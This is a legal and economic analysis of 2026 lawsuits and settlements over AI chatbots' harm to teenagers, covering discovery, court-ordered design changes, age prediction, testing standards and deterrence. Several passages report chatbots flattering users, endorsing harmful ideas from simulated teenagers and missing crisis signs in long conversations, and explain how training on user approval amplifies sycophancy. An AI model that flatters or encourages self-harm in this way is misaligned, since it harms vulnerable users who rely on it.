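Although Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, the trial made public Brockman's journal, private text messages and emails among the company's leaders, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable mission. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

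Musk's lawyers had fought for such records long before the trial. Eslinger (2025) reports in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* that in July 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. According to Swift, another ruling that October required Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had left the company, to produce a memo about Brockman that the board had read before it fired Altman.

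Other plaintiffs soon benefited from the testimony. Florida sued OpenAI within weeks of the verdict and quoted Sutskever's testimony that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". It also quoted testimony from a former director, Tasha McCauley, that others at the company copied the lying. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over testimony that Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had given in Musk's case. OpenAI produced transcripts without the exhibits, so Wang threatened to fine it $100 a day. That is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a judge can impose much harsher penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that missing evidence was damaging.

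Documents from one lawsuit aren't automatically available in another. In February 2025, a judge refused OpenAI's request for a "broad swath" of documents from a copyright case against Meta, according to Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* (2025). He found the request out of proportion to what OpenAI needed.

The Musk papers are also well known but of limited use to families, because they concern money, control and trust among executives and contain little about how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a person's dishonest character to prove that he lied on a particular occasion, so Florida may struggle to show a jury the remarks about Altman's lying. Extracts can also mislead. Musk's lawyers quoted a line from Brockman's diary about wanting a for-profit company, and OpenAI published longer notes from the same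 day in *The truth Elon left out* to argue that the lawyers had omitted the context.

### From a lawyer's files to the public

A document from discovery can become public when a lawyer shows it to a jury, as happened with Brockman's journal and, in New Mexico, with Meta's research on teenagers.

Documents can also become public when lawyers attach them to motions. In the federal courts of California and neighbouring states, a company generally needs "compelling reasons" to seal documents attached to a motion that could decide the case, and news organizations can ask the judge to unseal documents. A company can often justify keeping its classifier thresholds secret, because publishing them could help people evade the safeguards. It would have a harder time justifying secrecy for an old warning that is merely embarrassing.

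A state can also use a complaint to quote what it has learned, as California did, or make publication a condition of settlement, as states did with the tobacco companies and Juul. Florida law restricts court orders that conceal a public hazard, which could help the state's attorney general resist a broad order to seal the case against OpenAI.

The Character.AI cases did not produce a full public record through any of these routes. The families settled before trial, so no jury saw the companies' files or checked Megan Garcia's allegations about Google against Google's internal records.

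The families had good reasons to settle, since a trial would have made them relive their children's deaths with no guarantee of winning. But the settlement meant that other parents lost a chance to learn what the companies knew. Kentucky can still seek the same records in its own suit because the settlement doesn't bind the state, but it now has to get them from a bankrupt company.

### Other people's conversations

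Orders to produce chat logs expose people who have nothing to do with the lawsuit. The 20 million conversations in the copyright case came from users who never agreed to share them with a newspaper's lawyers. In ordering OpenAI to produce them, Judge Wang relied on the sample's small size compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI holds, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Judge Stein agreed she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

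Those safeguards are reasonable when lawyers are searching for copied news articles. They would protect users less in a case about self-harm, because a girl who describes her school, her illness and a fight with her father may be recognizable without her name. A court could reduce the risk by having a neutral expert read the conversations on OpenAI's own systems and report only the totals. The families' lawyers would then have to trust the expert's judgment about which responses were dangerous.

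### Do companies write less down, or test less?

Discovery gives a company a reason to keep its worst findings off paper, and there is good evidence that companies respond to it. In the federal antitrust case over Google Search, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that the company had for years told employees to avoid certain antitrust terms in writing. Its chat system also deleted many messages after 24 hours by default. As mentioned earlier, R.J. Reynolds's planners changed the ages in a forecast about young smokers from one year to the next.

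In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had tried to limit the company's liability by advising researchers to block or change findings about harm to teenagers. She ordered Meta to hand over the messages containing that advice, because attorney-client privilege doesn't cover legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. The ruling shows that fear of liability can lead a company to distort its safety research, but also that attempts to hide findings can become evidence.

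The evidence that companies stop testing is weaker. In the 1990s, many US states let companies keep their own environmental audits out of court, on the theory that fear of lawsuits discouraged audits. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that these laws made little difference to whether companies did audits. AI developers also need many of their tests for commercial reasons, since they can't improve a model without measuring it. The tests they are most likely to drop are those that mainly look for harm, such as a study of how heavy use affects lonely teenagers.

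Staff warnings may be the source of evidence most easily lost. Alabama's demand for the names of everyone who has raised a concern could help the state find honest witnesses, but an engineer who expects to be named may raise the next concern in conversation instead of in writing. The protection against retaliation that the states demand will help only if the engineer believes it will work.

Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective, so a developer can improve its safeguards without conceding the case. Aviation law goes further by barring people who sue over a crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, although they can still gather the facts themselves. A similar rule could protect a developer's analysis of why a safeguard failed. Families would lose little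 if they could still get the chat logs, the original test results and the warnings that staff wrote before the child was hurt.

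## Can courts and settlements dictate how a chatbot is designed?

Courts and settlements can dictate some of a chatbot's features, such as age checks and alerts to parents. They have much less control over what the chatbot writes, because a developer can make harmful replies rarer but can't guarantee there will be none. In August 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to keep its chatbots out of romantic and sexual conversations with minors. Companies have made most other changes so far while facing lawsuits but no court order.

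### What the companies have changed

| Date | Change | Lawsuits at the time | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | The Raines had sued a month earlier | Press coverage; letter from 44 attorneys general; federal inquiry |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Garcia's case was heading for trial | Federal inquiry; new California law; Senate bill |
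| January 2026 | OpenAI introduces age prediction | Seven more suits had arrived in November | OpenAI's plan to allow adults more explicit content |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Several suits blamed this model | Few users still chose it |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida had sued in June | Subpoena from a coalition of states |

ChatGPT's parental controls have the clearest link to a lawsuit. OpenAI promised them on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, and a week later said they would arrive within a month. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, turn off memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress, according to Dexerto's *OpenAI adds new parental controls for ChatGPT teen users*. The New York Times reported Adam Raine's death on the day of the suit, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the suit from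 that of the publicity.

The evidence that lawsuits forced a design change is more mixed for Character.AI. When the company announced its ban in October 2025, it cited news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the families suing it. The lawsuits may still have influenced the decision, since a defendant has good reason not to credit the plaintiffs. But legislators may have influenced it too, because California had adopted a law on companion chatbots two weeks earlier, and two senators had proposed barring minors from such chatbots the day before.

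OpenAI had a commercial reason to predict users' ages. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* points out that the company needed to know who was an adult because it planned to let adults see some content it had previously restricted. The lawsuits probably affected the timing. OpenAI published its plan in September 2025, on the day that Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Building towards age prediction*, OpenAI put teenagers' safety "ahead of privacy and freedom".

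The case that litigation drove a change is weakest for the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI had already tried to withdraw the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it after users complained that they missed its warmth. When OpenAI later retired the model, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

ChatGPT for Teens came two months before most of the state suits, so only Florida's suit and the states' investigations could have influenced it. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reports that the product tells users ChatGPT has no consciousness or feelings, to discourage them from forming a relationship with the chatbot.

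OpenAI could reverse any of these changes. A court can more easily order the company to keep a safeguard than design a new one, because the company has already shown that the existing safeguard is feasible. Meta improved its protections for teenagers while New Mexico was suing it, and the judge barred it from weakening the required minimum protections for five years without the state's written agreement or his permission.

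### New Mexico's order on Meta's chatbots

The chatbot terms take up one paragraph of the 68-page judgment from the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. Meta must "prohibit and prevent" users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. It must also stop adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such an interaction with someone under 18.

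Judge Bryan Biedscheid criticised Meta for expressing "exasperated surprise" that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed, after it had spent much of the trial describing how they get around its safety tools. He found it "reasonably expected" that people would misuse the chatbots. A family could cite this finding against OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use, although it doesn't bind a California court.

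The order is narrow and has no chatbot terms on suicide, eating disorders or flattery, which are central to the suits against OpenAI. Biedscheid also refused to appoint a monitor. Meta must file a progress report every six months, and New Mexico can return to court if it finds a violation, so the state will probably have to test the chatbots itself.

Meta said it would appeal, and the judgment sets no deadline for introducing the new measures (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects the appeal to take "months, if not years" (KANW, 2026). If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal.

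The order does not protect teenagers outside New Mexico. Torrez said he had hoped the national settlement would include the same chatbot ban (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). A company can also leave a small state rather than comply. The Washington Examiner's *Meta threatens to shut down apps in New Mexico* reports that, before the ruling, Meta said it might have to withdraw its apps from the state if it could not find a workable response to the state's demands. That threat would be far less believable in a large state like California.

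### Why a chatbot is harder to control than a feed

Meta can enforce a two-hour limit with a timer, and an auditor can check that the timer works. A chatbot developer has no equivalent switch to stop a model from encouraging self-harm. Training makes such replies less likely, and filters catch some of those that remain.

Even a very low failure rate affects many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was 1.2 million people a week. If ChatGPT mishandled one in a thousand of those cases, it would fail 1,200 people a week. At that rate, OpenAI would always be in breach of an order that ChatGPT never fail, however hard it tried to comply.

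**Sycophancy.** A chatbot can learn to flatter even if no one at the company wants it to. Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, or count users' thumbs-up ratings. They train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the chatbot to write replies that the second model rates highly.

If people prefer a flattering reply to a candid one 60% of the time, then under a standard formula for this kind of training, the odds of a flattering reply rise by a factor of (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1/β), where β measures how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. At β = 0.1, a common value, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. A chatbot that began by flattering people half the time would end up flattering them about 98% of the time. Real training rarely follows the formula exactly, but it can turn a mild preference among users into something the chatbot does almost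 every time.

A family that wants to treat sycophancy as a design defect can point to a specific decision, training on users' approval, and a specific alternative, giving that approval less weight. This is more precise than complaining that a chatbot is "too agreeable." A court could order a developer to stop using minors' ratings in training, and an auditor could check the records. The order would not eliminate sycophancy, because paid adult raters can prefer flattery too.

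On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that during a long exchange "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, most of that text is the user's words and the chatbot's earlier replies, and only a small part is the developer's instructions. If the chatbot has been sympathizing with a girl's wish to starve herself, it is likely to keep doing so.

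Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful, a conversation with five replies has about a 0.5% chance of including at least one harmful reply, and a conversation with 300 has about a 26% chance. A company that tests its chatbot only on single questions will miss this added risk.

As an alternative design, a developer could limit the length of minors' conversations, or have a separate model check the whole conversation at intervals for signs of a crisis. Character.AI went further and banned open-ended chat for minors. The ban is easy to enforce, but it also takes the chatbot away from teenagers who used it harmlessly.

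### How many people does an age check get wrong?

Like Meta's new rules, OpenAI's safeguards for minors depend on knowing which users are minors. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users automatically get the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the company's system estimates that they are under 18. The system considers signals such as what time of day someone uses ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the estimate can change, so an adult may be moved to the teenage version and have to verify their age to leave it.

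To see how the errors add up, suppose 100 million account holders claim to be adults, but 5 million of them are minors. The company can set its system to be strict or lenient. The detection rates below are invented.

| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Minors detected | 90% | 70% |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Number of minors missed | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Number of adults wrongly flagged | 4,750,000 | 950,000 |
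| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 51% | 21% |

The strict setting correctly classifies 95% of adults, but adults outnumber minors 19 to 1, so just over half of the people it flags as minors are adults.

The two errors also put unequal pressure on the company. An adult who lands in the teenage version will complain or cancel a subscription, while a 15-year-old who passes as an adult will probably keep quiet. The company therefore has a reason to choose the lenient setting. A court order or settlement should limit the share of minors misclassified as adults, as Meta's settlement does, instead of requiring "accurate" age prediction.

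Adults lose some privacy under stricter age checks. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Fortune that Meta's settlement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance". Checks of documents or faces can also fail, and Gioino notes that children have drawn facial hair on themselves to fool age-estimation software.

Biedscheid concluded that the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act prevented him from ordering Meta to ask children under 13 for personal data or track them passively, even to establish their age. He added that the Act also restricts the data a company needs to train a better age-prediction model. OpenAI could raise the same objection if a state asked a court to make it identify users under 13.

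### How do chatbots respond to teenagers in crisis?

Several researchers have tested chatbots by posing as teenagers. In a 2025 study, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional troubled teenagers, who each proposed harmful or unwise ideas. The chatbots endorsed 19 of 60 proposals, and none opposed every idea it received. Most supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month.

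In a study published in JAMA Network Open in October 2025, Ryan Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots on simulated adolescent health emergencies, including suicidal thoughts. General-purpose assistants responded appropriately about 83% of the time, compared with about 22% for companion chatbots. This suggests that a product's purpose matters a lot, and that safer behaviour was already feasible when the worst companion chatbots were on sale.

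Longer tests of general-purpose assistants gave less reassuring results. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often handled explicit mentions of suicide well but missed warning signs spread across longer conversations. In January 2026, Common Sense Media found that xAI's Grok did not reliably identify teenage test accounts and supported testers' reluctance to discuss their mental health with an adult.

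These results go out of date quickly, and all of them predate ChatGPT for Teens. The main public critic of that product on this point is Oregon, which is suing OpenAI. Independent researchers have also used different scenarios and standards, so their percentages are not comparable. A court would need one agreed test, repeated on each new version.

### What could an order specify?

In federal court, an injunction must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do or stop doing, and many states have a similar rule. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order that required LabMD, a medical-testing company, to run a "reasonable" data-security programme, because the standard was too vague to enforce. An order to make a chatbot "reasonably safe for teenagers" would have the same weakness.

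Biedscheid applied a similar principle to Meta when he rejected New Mexico's proposals for the company's recommendation algorithms as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". In his view, the state's proposed monitor would have decided both which kinds of pollution to measure and how much was acceptable. He had warned at trial that he was not "a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one", News From The States reports.

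His own chatbot ban is also imprecise because he did not define "romantic". For example, it is unclear whether the ban applies when a chatbot reads Romeo's lines so that a 16-year-old can rehearse Juliet's. The requirement that Meta improve its detection of new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over the five years is ambiguous too. If Meta detects 60% now, the target could be 63% or 65%.

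The easiest terms to enforce are those that require specific features, such as parental alerts or a limit on conversation length. An order could also require a process, such as testing every new model on long conversations before minors can use it. An auditor can verify that the company followed the process, but the company might follow it perfectly and still release a dangerous chatbot.

A maximum failure rate deals with the behaviour itself. For example, a consent judgment could require the following:

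- Independent clinicians write 3,000 simulated conversations with teenagers in crisis, a third of them longer than 200 messages.
- The company does not see the conversations in advance, and the clinicians replace them regularly.
- An auditor runs the test before each new model reaches minors and every three months afterwards.
- The chatbot may encourage self-harm or miss a clear crisis in no more than 1% of the conversations.
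- The auditor also counts how often it interrupts harmless conversations.
- If the chatbot fails, minors keep the previous version, provided that it still passes, or lose open-ended chat until a version does.

Passing 300 test conversations without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that a chatbot's true failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such conversations.

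The parties would find it hardest to agree on what counts as a failure. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But the clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A settlement would need written grading rules and a way to resolve disagreements, or the parties would fight over every result near the limit.

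An auditor should also examine a sample of real conversations, since simulated teenagers may not behave like real ones. Meta's settlement already gives its auditor access to internal data. But chat logs are much more intimate than screen-time records, so the auditor would need the same privacy limits as a neutral expert who reads logs in discovery.

### The free-speech objection

Biedscheid chose not to restrict autoplay partly because of doubts about the First Amendment, but he restricted what Meta's chatbots may discuss without analysing whether the amendment allowed it. Meta can raise this inconsistency on appeal, because a ban on romantic conversation regulates content far more directly than a ban on autoplay does.

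The part about sexual conversations with minors is the easiest to defend, since states have some power to keep sexual material from children even when adults may lawfully see it. The part about romance without sex is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that states have no general power to restrict the ideas children may encounter. The term about adults is broader still and, read literally, would stop a woman from discussing her childhood sexual abuse with Meta's chatbot. A narrower ban on simulated sexual conversations would avoid this.

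An order against encouraging suicide could face a similar challenge. In 2014, the Minnesota Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide because the ban covered too much protected speech, but upheld the ban on assisting suicide. A state could argue that a company's product deserves less protection than a person's speech, and that children need more protection than adults, but the law on both points is unsettled for chatbots.

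Recent rulings on social media may not help the states much. Meta is appealing a decision that its feeds are probably not expressive, according to MLex's *Meta seeks stay of Calif. social-media addiction law pending appeal* (2026). Even if Meta loses, a chatbot developer can argue that its product generates its own text instead of arranging other people's posts as a feed does.

As in the family suits, the free-speech objection is weaker against features such as parental alerts. Rules about training data are also fairly easy to defend, although a developer could argue that they burden speech. A test of how often the chatbot encourages self-harm is more vulnerable because someone has to judge what the chatbot says. States are more likely to get such a test from a settlement than from a court order, because a company can agree to terms that a judge might hesitate to impose.

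## Are the sums large enough to change a frontier developer's decisions?

The sums are probably large enough to make a frontier developer add cheap safeguards, such as parental alerts, but too small to make it delay a major model. Meta's settlement with the states costs it less than 1% of its revenue each year. A similar payment would be harder for OpenAI, which relies on investors to cover its losses.

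### When does it pay to be careful?

In the standard economic model of deterrence, a company takes a precaution if it costs less than the liability the company can expect to avoid:

B < (p₀ − p₁) × q × L ÷ (1 + r)^t

- B is the cost of the precaution.
- p₀ and p₁ are the chances of harm without and with the precaution.
- q is the chance that, if harm occurs, someone traces it to the company, sues and gets paid.
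- L is the amount the company then pays.
- r is the yearly rate at which the company discounts future payments, and t is the number of years before it pays.

The table uses an invented example in which a chatbot company is considering a $100 million safeguard that would cut the chance of causing $2 billion of harm from 30% to 10%. Each row adds one complication to the row above.

| Assumption | Expected liability avoided |
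|---|---|
| The company always pays in full, at once | $400 million |
| It has only a 40% chance of having to pay | $160 million |
| It pays five years later, discounted at 12% a year | $91 million |
| It has only $500 million to pay with | $23 million |

The safeguard is worth buying for the company only in the first two rows, although users face the same danger in all four. A court could offset the 40% chance by making the company pay 2.5 times the harm, which is one economic argument for punitive damages.

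In a 1986 paper, the economist Steven Shavell called the problem in the last row the "judgment-proof problem". A company cannot lose more than it has, so it has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond that amount. Character.AI is close to this position because a family that won $100 million from it could not collect most of the award.

The problem is milder under negligence law, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the harm still happens. If the safeguard counts as reasonable care, it removes all liability. After accounting for the doubt and delay, the safeguard is then worth $136 million to a company that can pay in full, but only $34 million to the company with $500 million.

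### What Meta's payments amount to

Meta had revenue of $201 billion in 2025, according to Newsday (2026), and a profit of about $60 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*.

| Event in 2026 | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Share of 2025 profit | Meta's share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury verdict, March | $375 million | 0.2% | 0.6% | Up 5% within hours |
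| New Mexico nuisance order, August 6 | $567 million | 0.3% | 0.9% | Down less than 0.5% after hours |
| National settlement, August 26 | $12.2 billion to $17.2 billion over ten years | 0.6% to 0.9% a year | 2.0% to 2.9% a year | Up about 1% at the close |

New Mexico's two awards together come to about 1.6% of Meta's annual profit. The national settlement costs Meta two or three days' revenue each year. Paying in instalments also makes the settlement cheaper. The guaranteed instalments total $11.7 billion, but they are worth only about $8 billion today if they are equal and discounted at 8% a year.

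PC Gamer's *Meta to pay $375 million for 'thousands' of children's safety violations* reports that Meta's shares rose after the March verdict. Investors may have feared a larger award, since the jury gave the state less than a fifth of what it wanted. Share prices respond to surprises, so a payment that investors expect may not move them at all. On the day of the national settlement, Hong (2026), in *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger*, put Meta's market value at $1.46 trillion. A 1% rise added nearly $15 billion, about as much as Meta had agreed to pay over ten years. But shares often move by 1% for unrelated reasons, so this is weak evidence that investors welcomed the deal.

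New Mexico's awards also look small partly because the state has only about 2.1 million people. Meta owes roughly $440 per resident. At that rate, it would owe the whole country about $150 billion, or two and a half years of its profit. The national settlement comes to between $42 and $60 per resident of the places that signed it, so Meta had a strong financial reason to settle before other states could win what New Mexico had won.

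### How per-violation penalties multiply

California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey reached their $1.4 trillion claim against Meta in a similar way, by multiplying the number of alleged violations by the fines in their laws. The Next Web's *Meta says four states want $1.4 trillion in penalties* reports that they based the number of violations on how many young users they thought Meta had affected. The states' own filings are sealed. JURIST's *Meta says state AGs seek $1.4T over youth safety claims* (2026) adds that the total included disgorgement.

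At $5,000 per violation, reaching $1.4 trillion would take 280 million violations, nearly five for every resident of the four states. The states therefore probably counted several violations per teenager or applied higher fines. Meta argued that each penalty requires a "separate, affirmative act" of wrongdoing. Under that rule, a misleading advertisement that a million teenagers saw might count as one violation.

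California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the states were not seeking a specific amount and accused Meta of drawing attention to the figure, according to OPB's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). Meta had a reason to do so, because an absurd figure makes the whole case look unreasonable.

The settlement came to about 1% of the claim, although it covered 47 states instead of four. The states had several reasons to accept so little:

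- Judges can set penalties far below the maximum. Legal experts thought anything close to $1.4 trillion was unlikely, as Fortune (2026) reports.
- The US Constitution bans excessive fines, so a higher court would probably have reduced a penalty that large.
- The states could have lost at trial or on appeal.
- Meta could not have paid. The claim was close to its entire market value, and Education Week (2026) says that paying it would have bankrupted the company.

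Increasing the potential damages beyond a company's total worth also would not deter it further, because a $1.4 trillion judgment would ruin Meta as completely as a $3 trillion one.

To illustrate how much the count could matter, suppose a chatbot has 200,000 teenage users in a state that caps penalties at $10,000 per violation, as Arizona and Florida do. These figures are not an estimate for any company.

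| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advertisements | 40 | $400,000 |
| Teenagers whom a proper warning would have kept away (38%, the equivalent of New Mexico's count) | 76,000 | $760 million |
| All teenage users | 200,000 | $2 billion |
| Each teenage user, once a month for two years | 4.8 million | $48 billion |

The highest figure is 120,000 times the lowest for the same conduct. A company can't plan around a range that wide, so it has a reason to settle even if it expects a judge to choose a low figure.

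Meta's payments give a more realistic range for what OpenAI might pay. The eleven states suing OpenAI over harm to minors have about 83 million residents. At the national settlement's rate per resident, they would get between $3.5 billion and $5 billion in total. At New Mexico's rate, they would get about $37 billion. Oregon's demand for $2.035 billion comes to about $480 per resident, slightly more than New Mexico won. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it should pay less because teenagers spend less time on ChatGPT than on Instagram.

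### Can OpenAI and Anthropic afford it?

Meta can pay out of profit, but OpenAI has none, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Most of the figures below come from Dina. The others, Anthropic's revenue and cash, come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the registration statement for the company's stock-market listing.

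| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue, 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Latest quarterly operating loss, counting pay in shares | About $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Cash | Expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, and $40 billion more in 2027 | $131 billion before its listing |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion in its current funding round | About $1.4 trillion on the stock market |

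OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026. If it paid the eleven states $3.5 billion to $5 billion over ten years, the yearly cost would be 1.0% to 1.4% of that revenue, a slightly heavier burden than Meta's. That yearly cost would also equal three or four days of OpenAI's current cash burn. The company could absorb it fairly easily, and it forecasts that revenue will grow to about $105 billion in 2027.

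A $37 billion judgment would be different, because it would exceed OpenAI's revenue for all of 2026. In early December, the company was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) had reported some success in raising money a month earlier. But OpenAI would struggle to raise another $37 billion to pay for past conduct, since that money would not fund computing power or growth for investors.

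Anthropic is much better placed. It had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that this was an accounting effect of its rising share price, and that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. Its listing then raised a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, or more than $100 billion according to Dina. Anthropic is therefore the developer most able to pay, but it is also one of the least exposed to suits over minors.

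### Listing documents

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company must describe the main risks to its business in a registration statement. OpenAI filed one confidentially in June 2026. Days later, news broke of the investigation by 42 attorneys general (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Florida had sued OpenAI the same month, and The Next Web noted that the company would have to disclose the suit. A confidential filing becomes public only shortly before the company markets its shares, and OpenAI has postponed its listing.

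These disclosures create another group of possible plaintiffs. People who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement leaves out something important, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Suppose OpenAI sells $60 billion of shares, and the price falls 10% when a court releases an internal study showing that ChatGPT harms teenagers. The buyers could claim up to $6 billion, more than the eleven states would get under the terms of Meta's national settlement.

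The length of Anthropic's published list of risks is poor evidence that the prospect of lawsuits has changed what the company does. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of them, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. They include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes. But a long list of warnings is easy to publish and helps protect a company from shareholders who might later say it hid a danger. Mowshowitz thinks the document still plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

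### Insurers

Insurance normally weakens deterrence because the insurer pays, although it can restore some deterrence by charging careless companies more. AI developers may not get enough insurance for either effect to matter much. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is about a seventh of what Oregon alone is demanding. The next month, the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions.

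According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns that even the entire insurance industry may lack the money or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. The developer would then have to pay until it ran out of assets, and the victims would bear any remaining losses.

Insurers may also refuse to pay under the policies developers do have. Liability policies usually cover accidents, not harm the customer expected or intended. Meta's insurers used this argument in Delaware to avoid paying for its defence in the social media cases. An internal warning that helps a family prove the company knew of a danger can therefore also help the insurer refuse the claim. California also bars insurers from covering civil penalties that its attorney general wins under the state's unfair-competition and false-advertising laws.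 Developers have to pay these penalties themselves, so the penalties deter them more than insured losses of the same size would.

### Lenders, customers and executives

Dina reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which already makes borrowing expensive. Lenders also have a reason to watch the lawsuits, because people who win damages would compete with unsecured lenders for OpenAI's assets if it went bankrupt. If OpenAI borrowed $50 billion and the lawsuits raised its interest rate by one percentage point, it would pay an extra $500 million a year, which matches the upper estimate for a Meta-style settlement with the eleven states. It would also start paying before any court had ruled. But there is little public evidence that lenders have charged OpenAI more because of harm to children. They worry more about its losses and the general mood about AI.

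Business customers seem even less concerned. OpenAI says its enterprise run rate, the yearly revenue implied by its current sales to businesses, has doubled. A bank that uses ChatGPT to write code has no teenage users. It would care more if a court threatened to order a model withdrawn or gave outsiders access to the bank's conversations.

Executives may feel more pressure than their companies. Companies usually pay an executive's legal costs and any damages, but Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, lets them do so only if the executive acted in good faith. If Florida proved that Sam Altman had knowingly deceived parents, he might have to pay some of the penalty himself. He could avoid such a finding by settling, which gives him a personal reason to have OpenAI settle early.

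### A cost of doing business?

Cobb (2026) asks in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* whether the deal is a wake-up call or a cost of doing business. Meta's finances support the second view, since the company can pay every instalment without cutting anything important. Investors also barely reacted.

But in the deterrence model, a payment deters if the expected payment exceeds the cost of the precaution, whatever its share of revenue. Bonta told NPR that Meta could make its products safe for children and "still be wildly successful as a business". If he is right, safety would cost Meta little, and a fairly modest penalty can be enough. The crisis-detection system in the earlier invented example cost $9 million a year. A company that faced even a 5% chance of paying $350 million a year would save money by installing it, as long as the system removed that risk.

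A precaution that slows growth, however, could be expensive. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 averages nearly $9 billion a month. If holding back a new model for one month cost the company just 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $440 million, roughly what a Meta-style settlement with the eleven states would cost for a whole year. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position.

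OpenAI's dependence on outside capital makes it easier to threaten, especially just before a funding round or a listing, but also encourages it to take risks. Investors who want fast growth may punish a delay more quickly than a court punishes a dangerous product. A company that pays more for capital also has more reason to put off costs. In the first example, the company did not buy the safeguard because it was worth only $91 million at a discount rate of 12%. A richer company with a discount rate of 6% would value it at $120 million and buy it.

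The pressure on OpenAI therefore comes mostly from timing. A state ready for trial in the month before an OpenAI stock listing could get much better terms than one that wins the same case three years later.

Even a large fine wouldn't necessarily slow work on more capable models. A fixed payment for past conduct doesn't change how much the next model can earn, so a company with enough cash has the same reason to build it as before. The sums are also small compared with spending on computing power. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic alone has commitments of roughly $800 billion. The tobacco payments, by contrast, rose with every pack sold. A similar charge for each teenage user would give a developer a reason to have fewer teenagers on its chatbot, but not to build less powerful models.

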